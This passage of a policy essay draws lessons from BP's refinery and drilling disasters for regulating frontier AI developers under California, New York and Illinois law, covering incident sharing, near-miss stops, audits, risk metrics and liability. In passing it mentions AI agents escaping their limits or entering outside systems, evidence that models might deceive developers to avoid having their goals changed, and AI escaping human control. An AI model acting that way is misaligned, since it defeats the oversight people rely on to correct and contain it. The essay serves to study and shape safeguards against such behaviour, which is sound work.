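The case for looking at the whole company is probably stronger in AI than it was for BP. A refinery and an oil well use different equipment and staff, but a developer may train successive models with many of the same people, methods and data, so a weakness in one model can easily recur in the next. An order about a single model may also be out of date by the time it is final. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that OpenAI's small o3-mini, released only a few months after the full-size o1, matched o1 in math and coding.

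They reach the same conclusion for a different reason. They object to laws that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, because that amount is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. The o1 models do better when they have more time to work on a question, which uses computing power after training. A developer could also use a large regulated model to discover a better design, then build a powerful model with too little computation for the law to cover it.

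Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to a company instead, for example once its yearly spending on AI research passed a set amount. The rules could then cover dangers that are not tied to any one model, such as an insider sabotaging safety systems. They estimate that five to ten US firms work at the frontier of AI. They would keep some rules for models and uses, and they leave open how strict the company rules should be.

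The state laws already count affiliates' revenue when deciding whether a developer is large, and they require developers' frameworks to cover internal use of their models. But the New York penalty clause does not specify whether a violation by an affiliate or in another state makes the next one a "subsequent" violation. If such violations don't count, a developer that breaks the rules in both New York and Illinois could be treated as a first offender in each state.

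However, a broad order can miss the hazard that matters. The Endicott sentence applied to BP's drilling across the country, but it did not lead BP to examine the Alaskan pipeline that later leaked. A company's record is also a crude predictor of catastrophe, since many companies with poor records never have one. Regulators could use a poor record to decide where to look first, but they would still need evidence of a particular danger before ordering a company to stop.

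### Share records, and require someone to use them

MMS showed little sign of having considered BP's convictions in Texas and Alaska when it approved the Macondo plan. Like BP, AI developers will answer to several authorities at once.

All three states allow officials to pass on incident reports, but none requires it. California and Illinois officials may send them to the federal government and to state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets and security. New York's wording is the broadest, allowing its new office to send reports to any other governmental entity.

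The states will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The public therefore won't be able to tell from these reports which developers have had repeated incidents, and authorities in other states or countries will know only if someone chooses to tell them.

California and New York would each let a developer follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's own, if officials approve that rule. New York would still require the developer to send it copies of the federal reports. California does not require copies, so its officials could miss incidents that they now hear about directly.

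Secrecy is useful because a report on how an agent escaped could help attackers, and because a company may write less candidly if it expects prosecutors or competitors to read it. Authorities could withhold the technical details but share the basic facts, such as the developer, the type of failure and whether it has happened before.

BP's history gives a bigger reason to doubt that sharing would achieve much. MMS could easily have known about the convictions, but no procedure required it to consider what they implied for a new well. For AI, requiring regulators to consider a developer's record before making a major decision would probably help more than adding another reporting channel. The state laws give regulators few such decisions to make, because a developer does not need a safety permit to train or release a model.

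### Let a near miss trigger a stop

OSHA's 2010 agreement gave BP 90 days to reduce the most serious hazards at Texas City or shut the process down. A similar rule for AI could specify in advance which incidents require action. For example, if an agent entered an outside system without permission, the developer would have to suspend that kind of test or training until it had shown an independent body how the agent got out and why that could not happen again. It is reasonable to put the burden of proof on the developer because it has the logs and the engineers.

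Under the state laws, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Officials must then review the report, but the laws specify no further step. New York's office can write rules that require more information after an incident, though its rulemaking power concerns reporting and publication.

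Such a rule would have to stay in force while a company appealed. BP's 2009 challenge suspended the new repair deadlines at Texas City as well as the fines.

Companies may look less hard for incidents if finding one can halt their work. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring the same halt no matter who discovers the incident, and by heavily penalizing companies that hide one. In July 2026 the victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it, which suggests that a developer cannot count on keeping such incidents secret. An escape that affects only the developer's own computers would be much easier to hide, though.

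A stop can also cost more than it is worth. Suppose a stop costs a developer $100 million. If the possible accident would do $1 billion of damage, the threshold for a catastrophe in the state laws, the stop is worth its cost only if it reduces the chance of the accident by at least ten percentage points. For a $1 trillion catastrophe, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points would be enough. The case for automatic stops therefore depends on how bad the worst outcome could be, and experts disagree about that.

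Courts could also make near misses expensive. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed extra damages when an AI system causes a modest harm that could have been a catastrophe too large for the developer to pay for. Suppose a fault causes 1,000 small accidents for every catastrophe, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion more than the developer could pay. Adding $1 billion to the damages for each small accident would make the developer face the full expected cost in advance.

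A court would need to estimate the ratio of small accidents to catastrophes, which nobody knows for AI. Judge Rosenthal doubted that a court could even add up the losses of people already hurt by the Texas City explosion. Victims would also have to sue under ordinary injury law, because the New York and Illinois acts give them no right to sue over a violation.

### Check the fix before closing the case

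At Texas City, OSHA accepted BP's word that it had made the early fixes, and began its full check of the harder engineering work only shortly before the settlement expired. Regulators of AI developers could avoid this by setting a date for each stage of a repair and sending someone to test it.

Illinois has the most developed provision for outside checks. From 2028, large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes Illinois as the first state to require this. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and can face a penalty if it fails to have an audit. The bill passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according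 to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

The audit will measure a developer against the framework it wrote for itself. In 2009, BP's refineries did well in a similar check against the company's own targets, the same year OSHA proposed its record penalties at Texas City.

Fining a company for breaking its own framework also gives it a reason to promise less. In all three states, a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This lets the public see when a developer weakens its promises, but doesn't prevent it from doing so. An auditor would be more useful if it also checked whether the developer had fixed the causes of past incidents. BP drew up measures after a frozen pipeline burst in 2001, but had not carried them out when the Lisburne line burst in 2009.

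Some AI fixes may be impossible to verify. An engineer can test whether a relief valve opens at the right pressure, but a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe preliminary evidence that sophisticated models might deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed. They note that researchers disagree about what this evidence implies for behavior outside experiments.

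An auditor can check the barriers around a model more easily than the model itself. The auditor can check whether an agent in a training run can reach the internet, who receives an alarm if it does, and whether staff can shut it down. The incidents of 2026 involved failures of these barriers, so verifying them would have been useful even if nobody could fully verify the models. The auditor would need its own access to the systems. At Texas City, BP's outside auditor inspected the refinery only for its first report and relied on information from BP after that.

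### Measure the danger, not the number of violations

OSHA charged $70,000 for each willful violation at Texas City, whether or not it could have caused an explosion, and BP's managers tracked injury rates, which were a poor measure of the risk of major accidents. A regulator could repeat both mistakes with AI by counting late documents, offensive answers or requests that a model should have refused. These faults are easy to count and some of them matter, but a developer could reduce them all without making it any harder for an AI agent to escape.

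Measures closer to process safety would show how strong the barriers against a catastrophe are. A regulator could ask how often AI agents get past their limits in exercises, how long staff take to notice, and how many independent safeguards would have to fail before an agent could do serious harm. OSHA's 2010 agreement ranked the hazards at Texas City in a similar way.

The state laws move in this direction by tying the size of a penalty to the severity of the violation. But the maximums are too low for penalties to differ much. California requires a developer to publish the languages that a new model supports and to report critical safety incidents. Violating either requirement carries a penalty of up to $1 million, so the worst concealment can cost at most $1 million more than a trivial omission.

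The threshold of 10^26 operations has a similar weakness. Officials can count operations, but Ball and Ramakrishnan found no research showing that models above the threshold are particularly likely to be dangerous. The count can also be disputed, because a developer may use computing power to generate training data or restart a failed training run from an earlier point, and the law has to specify whether that work is part of the total. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027.

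Measuring catastrophic risk directly would be better than counting violations if anyone could do it reliably. Engineers at Texas City could estimate the chance that a safeguard would fail because the industry had decades of experience with valves and sensors. AI developers have little comparable data, and a precise-looking risk estimate could falsely reassure executives, as BP's injury rates did. Outsiders can at least check a count of violations.

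For now, regulators could give most weight to tests of specific barriers and treat overall risk estimates as uncertain. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that regulation at this stage should mainly help the public and policymakers understand the risks. Near-miss reports would help with that, which is another reason to require them.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Regulators knew what made a refinery safe. The hazards at Texas City were familiar, engineers had written standards for relief valves and automatic controls, and OSHA could cite BP for failing to meet them. MMS had no rule on negative-pressure tests before the Macondo blowout, but every expert at the trial agreed that BP had misread its test. Experts have no similar agreement about how to make a highly capable AI model safe.

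Weak industry standards can make an AI law harder for a court to enforce. Judge Beistline released BP from probation after the Lisburne spill because the company had followed accepted industry practice. An AI developer could use the same defense even if the whole industry's safeguards were weak. California's law requires a developer to describe how it incorporates standards and "industry-consensus best practices", which adds little if the consensus is poor.

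Strict liability avoids some of this difficulty because a court would not need to decide how careful an AI developer should be. The developer would have to pay for the harm it caused even if it had followed accepted practice, though victims would still have to show what caused the harm. But a company cannot pay more than it has. BP could pay for Macondo, whose total cost Lewis puts at more than $63.4 billion. A large developer could probably also pay for an accident that just reached the $1 billion threshold in the state laws.

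But suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets could spend $100 million to eliminate a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The precaution would save society an expected $1 billion. The developer can't lose more than its assets, so it would save an expected $50 million at most, and liability alone would not lead it to pay for the precaution. Compulsory insurance could help with smaller disasters, but insurers cannot cover unlimited losses either.

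Some AI catastrophes might also be irreversible. BP's well released oil for 87 days and did lasting harm, but engineers eventually sealed it. If someone copies a model's weights and spreads them, the developer cannot be sure of recovering every copy. If an AI system escaped human control, people might have no way to stop it. A system that relies mainly on making companies pay after a disaster, as BP mostly did for Macondo, is a poor fit for harm that nobody can undo.

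In one respect, AI developers should be easier to oversee. By Lewis's count, MMS was responsible for about 3,500 production platforms and 90 large drilling rigs in the Gulf. A US regulator of frontier AI would have five to ten companies to watch, so even a small agency could know each of them well.

An agency overseeing AI developers would need people who understood the technology. Lewis writes that MMS lacked the expertise to challenge offshore companies when they pushed for less frequent pressure tests of blowout preventers, and that the companies got their way. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that the government is also short of technical expertise in AI. An agency that depended on developers to explain their own systems would have trouble telling whether a near miss was serious, or whether a developer had fixed its cause.
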